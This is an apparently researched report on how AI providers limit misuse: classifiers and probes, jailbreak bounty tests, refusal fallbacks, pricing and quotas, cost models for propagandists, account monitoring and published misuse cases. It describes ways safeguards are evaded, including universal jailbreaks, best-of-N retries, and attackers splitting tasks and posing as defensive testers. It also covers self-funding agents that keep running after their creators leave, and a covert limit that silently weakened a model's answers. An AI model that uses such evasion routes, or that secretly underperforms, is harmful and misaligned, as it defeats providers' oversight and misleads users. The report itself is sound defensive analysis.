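Anthropic's classifiers are the best documented. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built them from a list of plain-language rules, called a constitution. For chemical weapons, the rules forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and permit explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model without refusal training wrote sample requests and answers for each category, and software added translated and rephrased versions. The team then trained smaller language models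 on the labelled samples to distinguish forbidden from permitted content. To cover a new danger, the developer can change the rules, generate new samples and retrain the classifier without changing the main model.

The 2025 design used two classifiers. The first checked the user's request before the model began to answer. The second checked the answer as the model generated it, estimating after every token how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. Once the estimate passed a set threshold, the server stopped the answer. During testing, a server fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the second classifier had flagged the answer.

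*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which judges the answer together with the request because some answers look harmless on their own. It first runs a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already calculates while it writes. By the paper's estimate for one mid-sized model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The team trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens to keep one odd token from setting off an alarm.

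If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange too. The system combines the two scores, giving 55 percent of the weight to the probe and 45 percent to the classifier, and refuses if the result is too high. Anthropic ran this system silently on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system would have refused 0.05 percent. OpenAI has a similar system, whose first stage uses little compute and only picks out sensitive topics.

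A probe uses the model's internal calculations, so only whoever runs the model can use one. A firm that builds a product on someone else's API can add its own classifier, but that classifier can check only the text.

### What happens when a classifier fires

The mildest response is a warning that leaves the answer intact. A stricter provider blocks the answer or passes the request to a less capable model. On Anthropic's API, a blocked request returns a refusal that names the policy area, such as cyber or biology. This refusal can arrive before the answer starts or partway through. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes it from two other cases. A refusal that the model writes itself reaches the customer's software as an ordinary text answer, and an input that fails a validation check produces an error code.

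API customers can choose to have flagged requests sent automatically to a weaker model. If the classifier is triggered partway through a streamed answer, the weaker model continues from the text so far, and the response records which model took over. Later messages in that conversation may then go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. The switch is automatic in most of Anthropic's own apps. Under the current arrangement, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Claude Opus 5.

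Falling back to a weaker model makes false alarms less harmful, since an honest user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. An attacker who trips the classifier gets no more help than the weaker model can give. Some requests have no fallback, though. Anthropic also charges for some refusals that come before any output, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It does this only in areas where it measures few false alarms, which include biology but not cybersecurity. When a refusal interrupts an answer in any area, the customer pays for the request and the text already sent.

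A provider can also weaken an answer without telling the user, as Anthropic did in June 2026. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), a paragraph in the model's 319-page safety document disclosed that Fable 5 would deliberately give less effective help with cutting-edge AI development, and that the user would not see this happen. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Researchers objected within hours, and the company agreed to make the safeguard visible.

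Anthropic explained, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time. The company could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false alarms. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The reasoning has some merit, because every visible refusal gives an attacker a clue. But a silent limit harms the honest users it catches more than a refusal would. A researcher who gets poor code from a model that normally writes good code may conclude that the idea was bad and drop it. Users outside the 0.03 percent can't tell that they are unaffected, so they also have reason to doubt the answers they get.

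### Catch rates, false alarms and cost

Sharma and colleagues first tested a very strict prototype. They invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 took an active part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly all requests in a field. The attackers had ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After more than 3,000 hours, nobody had got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype would also have refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which no commercial service could accept.

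The team then built a more practical version, limited to chemical weapons. In an automated test, the system blocked more than 95 percent of the attempts with the classifiers, and 14 percent with the model's own training alone. The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. A version built the same way for the broader set of weapons refused about 1.74 percent of ordinary traffic. The system that people attacked for thousands of hours was therefore not the one with the low refusal rate.

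The developers focus on universal jailbreaks because building a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues assume an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful tester. If a project has twenty steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000. This calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard. An attacker who gets a partial answer may also be able to find the rest elsewhere.

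In the 2026 paper, people tried to bypass four designs. An attack counted as a serious bypass if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Serious bypasses found | Refusals on real traffic | Computing, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100% |
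| One classifier that reads both together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The clearest gain is in compute. If the system in the first row adds roughly the 23.7 percent that Sharma and colleagues measured, the one in the last row adds less than 1 percent. The gain in refusals is smaller. The final design had a refusal rate of 0.05 percent, compared with 0.073 percent for Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, though they contrast it with the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper. Two of the other designs refused less than the final one.

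The evidence on security at the bottom of the table is limited. Because only one bypass was found, the true rate could plausibly be more than five times the measured one, which would put it above the old system's measured rate. The tests also differed in the models protected, the questions and the rewards. Still, no one found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours against the final system, which is encouraging. Experts working outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the design in the third row, using considerable effort and automated tools.

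Even a very low refusal rate mostly affects innocent people, because so few users are dangerous. Suppose that ten requests in every million come from someone seeking a weapon, and that a classifier refuses 500 of the million, including nine of those ten. Then 491 of the 500 refusals, about 98 percent, affect people who meant no harm.

False alarms become much more common when safeguards cover a whole field instead of a few weapons. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model's safeguards, which covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation, fired in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. Because that figure is an upper limit and a session can contain many requests, it can't be compared directly with 0.05 percent of traffic. Security specialists noticed the false alarms at once. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive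 research at IBM's X-Force, saying that the model rejected even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post. Another specialist, Matt Suiche, found that asking it to write secure code set off the safeguards.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", a band of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are probably harmless. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier only reaches this band, where the answers are of little use. Outside testers who were offered a reward found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing before launch, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first test.

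Later models have been less strict. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes a probe that reads every request to Claude Opus 5 and passes on anything suspicious for a second check. Opus 5 hands over cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5 did. Anthropic had also kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training, so the model probably had less cybersecurity ability to guard.

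### What the provider leaves out of an answer

A provider also decides how much of the model's output to return. Users normally see only the token that the model picks, not the probabilities behind the choice. Suppose the model is completing a sentence about the capital of Australia and gives Canberra 90 percent and Sydney 6 percent. The text shows only "Canberra", while the probabilities also show how sure the model was and that Sydney was its most likely mistake. Customers can use the probabilities to find answers the model was unsure of. But a rival can also learn much more about the model from them than from the text alone, which makes distillation easier. Some providers therefore return only the probabilities of the leading candidates, or none.

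Many models also write out long reasoning before they answer, and providers often hide the full text. Anthropic's API gives customers a summary, and a classifier declines requests to reproduce the reasoning in the answer. The classifier can also decline legitimate requests, because developers commonly get better results by asking a model to fill in a "thinking" section before it answers. Anthropic advises them to ask for a short explanation or the supporting evidence instead.

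A model's reasoning is valuable training material for a competitor because it shows how the model reached its answer. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw reasoning from users. It also wanted to monitor that reasoning without first training the model to make it fit for users to read. A bank that wants to know why a model advised against a loan therefore gets a summary, and has to trust that nothing important is missing.

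### Fine-tuning without the weights

Some providers let customers change the model's behaviour without giving them the weights. An insurer might upload 50,000 letters from policyholders, each with the reply its staff wrote. The provider trains a copy of the model on them or, more cheaply, trains a small set of extra weights to use alongside the shared model. The insurer then gets a new model name to put in its requests. The model's answers now read like the staff's replies, but the insurer has no file that it could run elsewhere.

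The provider can inspect the letters before training, but that is a weak check by itself. Fifty harmful examples, which may be enough to weaken the model's refusals, would make up only 0.1% of the insurer's file, and each might look harmless on its own. Testing the finished model helps more. For example, the provider can send it requests that the original model refuses and count how many it answers. The provider can decline to deploy a model that fails, and can withdraw it later if the test missed something.

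The endpoint's classifiers also stay in place, and one that processes only text should work as before. A probe may need retraining, because fine-tuning changes the internal calculations it monitors. The drawback for the customer is that it must give its training data to the provider, which a hospital or law firm may be unwilling or unable to do.

### Changing a model after release

A provider can repair a model that people are already using. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and agreed the next day to make the hidden limit visible. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic could not immediately check nationality reliably, so it suspended access for everyone. It trained a new classifier and restored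 access on 1 July. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming.

In August Anthropic loosened the biology safeguard on Fable 5. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had launched the model with almost all biology blocked so that people in other fields could use it while the company worked on a more precise classifier. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85 percent less often. Everyday questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not.

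Nobody had to install these changes, but they may not all have been worth making. When Anthropic investigated the bypass, it found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration attack. Programmers may therefore be getting extra false alarms from a fix that removed little danger.

Customers cannot refuse such changes and cannot always see them. Earlier in 2026, developers complained that Anthropic had quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code, and made it worse. Researchers may not know what they measured. Someone who tested Fable 5 on everyday medical questions in July could have collected many answers from a weaker Claude model, although Anthropic's API names the model that answered, and would have got different results after the August update. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues,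 2026) describes the same problem at OpenAI. GPT-5 consists of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them, so it is hard to separate the model from the system around it or to compare one generation with the next.

Providers usually respond by offering dated versions. A customer can request claude-sonnet-4-20250514, for example, and keep getting the model from that date after newer ones appear. Anthropic has suggested this older version to customers who got frequent refusals from Claude Sonnet 4.5, because its restrictions were different. Dated versions also let a business test a new model before switching. But the dated name identifies only the model, so the provider can still change the classifiers around it, as Anthropic did twice with Fable 5 that summer.

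Providers also retire dated versions, and they have good reasons to do so. Each version ties up computing power, and an old model may have safeguards that the provider no longer trusts. Users may not accept those reasons. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT, but after complaints it restored the model for paying users within days. Researchers can partly protect themselves by saving every answer with the date and the model's name. Others can then check the analysis, but they can't rerun the experiment once the provider has retired the version.

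## Cost: prices, quotas and rate limits

Providers usually charge per token, and they limit each customer's token use per minute and spending per month. They do this mainly to cover their costs and ration scarce computing power. Charges and limits also make misuse more expensive, but often only slightly, because people who find one model too expensive to misuse can switch to another.

### How providers charge

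OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and the less powerful GPT-6.2 Sol at a quarter of those prices. Anthropic also charges $8 and $40 for Claude Fable 5.2, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. Output costs more because the model has to run again for each new token but can process many input tokens at once.

Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the example of a programming agent that runs for an hour on Claude Opus 5, reading 50,000 tokens and writing 15,000. The input costs 25 cents, the output 37.5 cents and the hour of running time 8 cents, for a total of 70.5 cents. If 40,000 of the input tokens repeat text that the provider has recently processed and stored, the total falls to 52.5 cents.

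Most of the other price differences have plain commercial explanations. Anthropic halves the price for customers who can wait for their answers, doubles it for those who want Fable 5.2 to run faster, and adds 10 percent for those who want the work done only in the United States. Large customers can negotiate discounts.

The price lists show no consistent safety surcharge on restricted models, where one would be most likely. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 and $100, twice as much as GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Rosalind, its restricted model for the life sciences, costs the same as GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2. Neither company's price list gives a safety reason for any of these prices, and OpenAI may charge more for GPT-6 Cyber simply because security teams will pay it.

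### Quotas and rate limits

A provider can also cap a customer's total use, even if the customer is willing to pay for more. The table below lists the monthly caps from Anthropic's *Rate limits* and OpenAI's *Rate limits*.

| Provider | Tier | How a customer reaches it | Monthly cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Start | Automatically, from usage history and account standing | $500 |
| Anthropic | Build | The same | $1,000 |
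| Anthropic | Scale | The same | $200,000 |
| OpenAI | Free | By being in a supported country | $100 |
| OpenAI | Build | $5 in total purchases | $500 |
| OpenAI | Launch | $100 in total purchases | $5,000 |
| OpenAI | Grow | $500 in total purchases | $200,000 |

Anthropic also gives new users a small amount of free credit, and may give new organisations lower limits than those in the table until they have built up a history.

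Rate limits work over shorter periods. Each minute, a customer in Anthropic's Start tier can send Fable 5.2 up to 4,000 requests and receive up to 100,000 output tokens. The allowance refills continuously. At $40 per million tokens, a customer running at the output limit would spend $4 a minute on output and reach the $500 monthly cap in about two hours. The monthly cap is therefore the tighter limit for anyone producing text in bulk.

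These limits apply to whole organisations, so a firm that builds a product on the API has to divide its allowance among its users. OpenAI advises such firms to cap each user's usage to protect against automated and high-volume misuse, and to cut off or manually review anyone who exceeds the cap.

### Do providers set prices or limits for safety?

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they limit API use partly to prevent abuse. Anthropic says its limits exist to "mitigate misuse and manage capacity", and that low starting limits help it prevent fraud and abuse. It also wants to stop customers from overspending by accident and to share resources fairly. OpenAI's reasons are abuse, fair access and server load, but its example of abuse is someone flooding the API with requests to overload it, which is an attack on the service rather than a use of the model to harm other people. Neither company explains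 how it chose its limits, or says that it set any of them to make a particular crime unprofitable.

There are few examples of providers using prices to control how their models are used. The clearest is Anthropic's charge for some refused requests, which is meant to deter attacks on its safeguards. Ansari looked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock, found no product that uses the energy or cost of inference as a signal for governance, and rated the idea speculative. With such a signal, a provider or regulator could, for example, look more closely at an account whose consumption suddenly multiplied. All four providers already count tokens for billing, so they have much of the data this would need. Ansari thinks that European rules on reporting data-centre energy use may push providers to measure the energy used by each request.

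In January 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI responded to misuse of its chatbot, Grok, by limiting image generation to paying subscribers, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Researchers had found that Grok was producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Musk's platform X described the restriction as an "extra layer of protection", according to LexisNexis' *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026).

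The price itself probably had little effect. TechSpot explained the change as a way to make users identifiable, since subscribers have to give X their details and a payment card, which makes it a form of gating. People who paid nothing could still generate images in the separate Grok app. Within a week, X announced further measures to stop Grok from undressing pictures of real people, which also limited what paying users could do.

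### A model of what controls cost a propagandist

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) is an early attempt to calculate how much a provider's controls cost a misuser. An influence operation is a covert campaign to sway opinion, for instance through thousands of fake social media accounts. Musser compared writing the posts by hand, with a hosted model whose provider bans misusers, and with an open-weight model that the propagandist runs. When a model writes the posts, a person checks each one before it goes out.

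| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| w | Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 |
| L | Posts that a person can write in an hour | 5 to 25 |
| α | How many times faster a person can review a post than write one | 2 to 10 |
| IC | Inference cost of one post | $0.0006 to $0.024 |
| p | Share of the model's posts that are good enough to use | Varies by scenario |
| λ | Chance that the provider detects the misuse, for each post generated | Varies by scenario |
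| P | Cost of getting back in after a ban | Half an hour to two hours of wages |
| FC | One-off cost of setting up an open-weight model | Varies by scenario |

The wages and writing speeds come from press reports about Russian operations. For a campaign of n usable posts, each usable post costs:

- by hand: w / L
- with the hosted model: (w / (αL) + IC + λP) / p
- with the open-weight model: (w / (αL) + IC) / p + FC / n

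Dividing by p accounts for the posts that the reviewer throws away. With average values from the table, a post written by a person costs 44 cents. A machine-written post costs about 1 cent for inference and 9 cents in wages for review. If three-quarters of the machine-written posts are usable, each usable one costs about 13 cents, a saving of 31 cents, or roughly $3 million over 10 million posts. Using the model saves money once about a quarter of its output is usable.

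If the provider detects and bans propagandists, each ban costs the propagandist $6.84 on average in time spent opening a new account. With a 0.1 percent chance of detection at each post, bans add less than a cent per post. At around 4 percent, they cancel the entire saving, and the propagandist goes back to writing by hand. Better detection adds no further cost after that, so monitoring can cost this campaign at most the $3 million that the hosted model would have saved.

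An open-weight model sharply lowers the maximum cost that monitoring can impose. If 70 percent of its posts are usable, compared with 75 percent for the hosted model, a usable post costs only about 1 cent more to produce. The propagandist will switch to it once bans add more than that to the cost of a usable post from the hosted model. Over 10 million posts, this comes to about $100,000 with the average values above. Musser's list of results gives a maximum of $740,000 for the same case, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's formula. Elsewhere the paper puts the maximum below $250,000 for an open-weight model that is 90 percent as reliable as the hosted one. On any of these figures, the open-weight model removes most of the cost that monitoring could otherwise impose.

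Setting up an open-weight model costs some money, so small propaganda campaigns may stay with a hosted one. In one of Musser's scenarios, the hosted model's provider has a 0.1 percent chance of detecting each post, and a propagandist can fine-tune an open-weight model to be as good as the hosted one for $600. The fine-tuned model is then cheaper for campaigns of more than about 130,000 posts. Training a new model from scratch for $4.6 million makes economic sense only above roughly 410 million posts, a number few governments would need.

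The price of inference hardly affects any of these results, because wages are much larger. Doubling it would add less than 2 cents to the cost of a usable post. A subscription fee can have more effect, since a banned user has to pay it again. Musser compares a free model that gives usable posts 85 percent of the time with one that always does but charges a $20 subscription fee. Once the chance of detection reaches about 0.09 percent per post, the propagandist prefers the free model.

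These figures are from 2023, and some are out of date. OpenAI then charged $60 per million tokens for its largest model, so 10 million posts of 40 tokens each would have cost $24,000. In November 2026 its GPT-6 Luna cost 25 cents per million output tokens on a slower service, or $100 for the same number of posts, excluding the cost of prompts. Current models may also need less human review, which would remove most of the remaining expense. Musser counted only the cost of writing the posts, and running a network of fake accounts may cost more. He also warned that propagandists might stay with a convenient service even when another is cheaper.

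At least one operation has moved to models it runs itself. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes a Russian network that set up more than 300 fake news and political websites in 2025. It was using its own copies of Meta's Llama 3 with the refusals removed, and Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the machines. The network may have cared more about secrecy than money, but either way, a Western provider could no longer raise its costs by closing accounts.

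### The price of the best substitute

Musser's result also applies to misuse other than propaganda. A provider's controls can raise a misuser's costs by no more than the extra cost of using the best unmonitored alternative instead of the hosted model.

Suppose someone wants to send 100,000 scam messages. A hosted model would cost $2,000, plus $3,000 to replace the accounts that the provider keeps banning. An unmonitored model can do the same job for $3,000 instead of $5,000, so the scammer switches to it. The provider's controls have raised the cost of the scam by $1,000, from $2,000 to $3,000, even though evading them would have cost $3,000.

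If the provider makes its bans twice as expensive to evade, the scammer still pays $3,000. But if someone releases a better open-weight model that can do the job for $2,200, the added cost drops to $200, even though the provider has changed nothing.

Whether $1,000 is enough depends on what the scam earns. If it brings in $2,500, the scammer would have made a $500 profit without the controls but now loses money. If it brings in $4,000, the scam is still profitable, but it would lose money if the unmonitored model weren't available, because the scammer would have to spend $5,000.

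The cost of using a substitute includes the cost of its disadvantages. An unmonitored model may need hardware and someone to set it up, and its messages may be less convincing. If it produced so few usable messages that the whole job cost $6,000, the scammer would stay with the hosted model and pay the full $3,000 for new accounts. Controls on the most capable models can therefore impose large costs as long as no other model can do the same work, but this protection shrinks as open-weight models catch up.

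### Agents that pay their own way

The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that earns money and pays for its own inference. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider agents that could keep running after their creators have lost interest or disappeared. Such an agent might sell freelance work or trade, keep its earnings in a cryptocurrency wallet, and buy inference from services that accept cryptocurrency. It can fund itself if, over some period:

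expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud servers + transaction fees + retries

Failed attempts add cost when an agent retries them. Safeguards can also raise this cost, because an agent may have to repeat or reword a request that a classifier blocks.

Suppose an agent earns $40 a day and spends $20 on inference and $10 on everything else, which leaves $10. If the provider raises the price of that inference to $35, the agent loses $5 a day, and $100 in savings would last 20 days. But if another company hosts an open-weight model and would charge $15 for the same work, the agent can switch to it and make $15 a day, more than it made before the price rise.

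The agent probably had not moved already because the better model earned it more. If the cheaper model's work brings in only $30 a day, the agent makes $5 a day after the move. If it brings in less than $25, the agent still goes broke.

In April 2026 Qu and colleagues thought that low earnings were still a serious obstacle, citing a result of 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index, a test in which agents attempt real freelance projects. By November Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent, and it cost less per token than the previous version. The score doesn't measure profit, because it leaves out the cost of the attempts and of finding clients. But even small earnings can cover the cost of running a model. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a model, MiniMax M2.5, that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run, or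 about $168 for a full week.

A provider that wants to stop a self-funding agent has better options than raising prices. Qu and colleagues point out that if the agent depends on one host or account, shutting that down stops it, however much money it has. A price rise would also affect every other customer's agents, including the useful ones.

### Which misuse price can discourage

Higher prices work best against users who need many answers and make little from each, such as spammers, some scammers, and self-funding agents with thin margins. If a spammer makes a hundredth of a cent from each message, a tiny price increase can turn that profit into a loss, unless a cheaper model would do.

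Price does almost nothing to deter someone who needs only a few very valuable answers. A thousand-word answer is about 1,300 tokens, which cost roughly 5 cents at $40 per million, so an attacker who needs 100 such answers to build a weapon would pay about $5. Even the fivefold price in the 2024 proposal for a separate biology endpoint would raise this to only about $27, so the passport check and the monitors would have to provide nearly all of the protection. Price would also do almost nothing to deter a criminal who wants one working exploit for a bank's computers.

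Distillation requires many answers, but each is worth a lot to the buyer. If a rival wanted to train its own model on a million answers from Fable 5.2, each 2,000 tokens long, the output would cost $80,000, a small sum for a company that trains large models. A quota could be more of an obstacle, since a rival limited to $500 a month per account would need 160 accounts to buy all the answers in one month. But a customer in Anthropic's Scale tier could buy them all through one account in under two days without exceeding the rate limit. OpenAI's highest standard tier requires only $500 in past purchases. Quotas of this size mainly restrain customers who have little history, and a patient misuser can build one up.

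Raising prices for everyone is also a poor way to target the few who do harm. Suppose that misusers account for $1 of every $1,000 that customers spend. If prices rise 10 percent and nobody changes their habits, misusers pay 10 cents more and everyone else pays $99.90 more. The honest customers hurt most are those who, like spammers, need many answers and have little money. They include students, charities that translate documents, and researchers who send a model thousands of test questions to find its faults. Some of them would move to cheaper models with weaker safeguards.

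A charge that applies only after a ban would be better targeted. A provider could ask each new customer for a $50 deposit, return it after six months of normal use, and keep it if the customer broke the rules. This would raise P in Musser's model without changing the price of inference. Honest customers would get their money back unless the provider banned them by mistake, but people who could not spare $50 would be shut out. The best unmonitored substitute would still limit the effect. In the example of the scam messages, switching costs $1,000, so the sender would switch if the deposits came to more than that.

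## Monitoring: what a provider can detect and do

A provider can ban a misuser or keep their deposit only if it notices the misuse. A classifier can immediately block some misuse that is visible in a single request. Other misuse looks like ordinary work until someone compares many requests, perhaps from several accounts, which requires the provider to keep records. Many customers who send a model their legal files or source code would prefer that the provider not keep those records.

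### From a log entry to a closed account

Software is usually the first to detect possible misuse. A classifier may score a request as suspicious, or another program may detect a change in how an account is used, such as when an API key normally used in a Leeds office starts sending thousands of requests at night from another country. The model may already have answered a flagged request, because a provider can flag requests that are not suspicious enough to block.

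The provider's software can then gather the account's recent activity and search for other accounts that share its payment card, device or network address, or that send nearly identical text. The results may strengthen a weak flag or reveal an innocent explanation for it.

Next, a person may read the conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that, by default, no employee can read stored conversations with the company's most capable models. When an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do.

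The provider then chooses a response, which the Frontier Model Forum thinks should be proportionate to the concern. It can warn the customer, slow the account down, suspend it or close it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a fairly gentle first step, in which AWS emails the account's registered address to ask how the customer uses the service. If nobody replies, AWS may suspend access, so a firm that doesn't check that inbox could lose its service over a misunderstanding.

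The provider can also report misuse to the authorities, and US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, OpenAI keeps images flagged as such material for manual review, even for customers with zero data retention.

Providers use their own judgement to decide when to report possible violence to the police. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over conversations about gun violence. Staff considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the case did not meet the company's threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious harm. In February 2026 the same person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and OpenAI later disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account after the ban. With a lower threshold, OpenAI might have alerted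 the police, but it would also have reported many people who were writing fiction or venting.

### One request or three weeks of requests

Suppose a customer asks for a script that lists every computer on a network. A week later the customer asks what an error message from a login server means, and a week after that, for the fastest way to compress a very large folder and copy it elsewhere. A system administrator or a thief might ask all of these things. But the computer names in all three requests belong to a hospital that has no connection with the customer, which suggests theft. A check that examines each request separately will probably miss this.

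A provider can also look for repeated attempts. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation independently has a 1 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. If the provider suspends the account after 20 refusals, the attacker's chance falls to about 18 percent.

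That counter needs only a tally of classifier results, which Anthropic keeps even for customers whose text it does not store. In the hospital case the tally would be empty, because no single request would have set off a classifier. To find the pattern, software has to reread the earlier requests in light of the later ones, which is possible only if somebody has kept them.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the same limitation. The company's older safety systems for customers with zero data retention judge each interaction individually, but some serious risks only become visible across several interactions.

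Monitoring also depends on how long the provider keeps requests. If it deletes them after 30 days, it can connect the three requests about the hospital. If an intruder waited six weeks between requests, the provider would never have two of them on record at once, unless it had already flagged one. But waiting would give the hospital more time to notice the break-in.

### Ten thousand false flags

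Monitoring accounts, like blocking requests, produces many false alarms because so few users are malicious. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 100 of them malicious. A detector that catches 90 percent of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the honest ones would flag 90 malicious accounts and about 10,000 honest ones. If the provider closed every flagged account, it would shut out about 111 honest customers for each malicious one.

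Suppose the provider then runs a second check on the flagged accounts that confirms 90 percent of the malicious ones and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the honest ones. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, 81 malicious and about 100 honest accounts remain flagged.

| Stage | Malicious accounts | Honest accounts | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
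| After the first detector | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After an independent second check | 81 | about 100 | 45% |
| After a second check that repeats some of the first one's mistakes | 81 | about 2,550 | 3% |

The independent second check makes human review practical. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per account, reviewing every account the first detector flagged would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Reviewing the 181 accounts left after the second check would take about 30 hours. However, the second check drops nine malicious accounts that the first had caught, so 19 of the 100 now go undetected.

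The last row of the table shows why the two checks should be independent. Suppose half of the 10,000 honest accounts belong to security professionals, whose work both checks can misclassify as an attack, and the second check wrongly confirms half of those professionals as attackers. Reviewers then receive 2,500 accounts from security professionals and 50 from other honest customers. Running a similar classifier again on the same text is likely to produce this result. A check that uses different evidence, such as whether the customer has passed identity checks or whether a payment card is stolen, should do better.

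A share of 45 percent is still too low to justify closing accounts automatically, but it does justify reading the conversations, which raises privacy concerns.

### What providers have caught

Anthropic has published several reports of misuse it found. In August 2025 it described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and then threatened to publish it. Anthropic closed the criminal's accounts, built a classifier for similar activity and gave technical details to the authorities.

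In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets and broke into a small number of them. It split the attacks into small tasks that looked harmless separately, and told the model that the work was defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent, closing accounts as it identified them. It also notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

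A third report, from September 2026, concerned an operation against about 50 organisations. One AI agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). This makes correlating the agents' logs more important, because each log contains only part of the attack.

In all three cases the attackers obtained data or credentials before Anthropic stopped them, so monitoring limited the damage rather than preventing it. Anthropic noticed the espionage in mid-September 2025, but the group may have started well before then, so it is harder to say how late the company was.

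Attackers can also divide their work between providers. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, mention a lone operator who compromised several Mexican government bodies using both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Anthropic and OpenAI would each have logged only part of that operation, and neither could have combined the logs without the other's help.

This evidence covers only detected operations, and providers choose which of those to publish. The number of targets rose from 17 to about 50 between the first report and the third, but that could reflect more ambitious criminals, better detection or which cases Anthropic found most interesting. The reports also don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows the total number of operations.

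Outside investigators could help estimate the share of misuse that a provider detects. Suppose police and security firms, working from victims' computers, find 20 operations that used a provider's model, 12 of which the provider had already caught. That would suggest a detection rate of about 60 percent if the 20 operations are typical. They may not be, because clumsy attackers are easier for everyone to catch. A provider could also hire testers to misuse the model from ordinary-looking accounts and count how many it catches.

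### Thirty days of records

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began to require 30 days of data retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that by April of that year, staff had finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve the company's safeguards.

The rule covers the Fable and Mythos models, which Anthropic calls Covered Models. It changed nothing for Claude users on consumer plans, because the company already kept their conversations, but organisations with zero data retention had to give up that arrangement wherever they wanted to use the new models. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that a customer can turn on retention in a single workspace and leave the others unchanged, so a law firm could use Fable for its own software in one workspace and an older model for client files in another.

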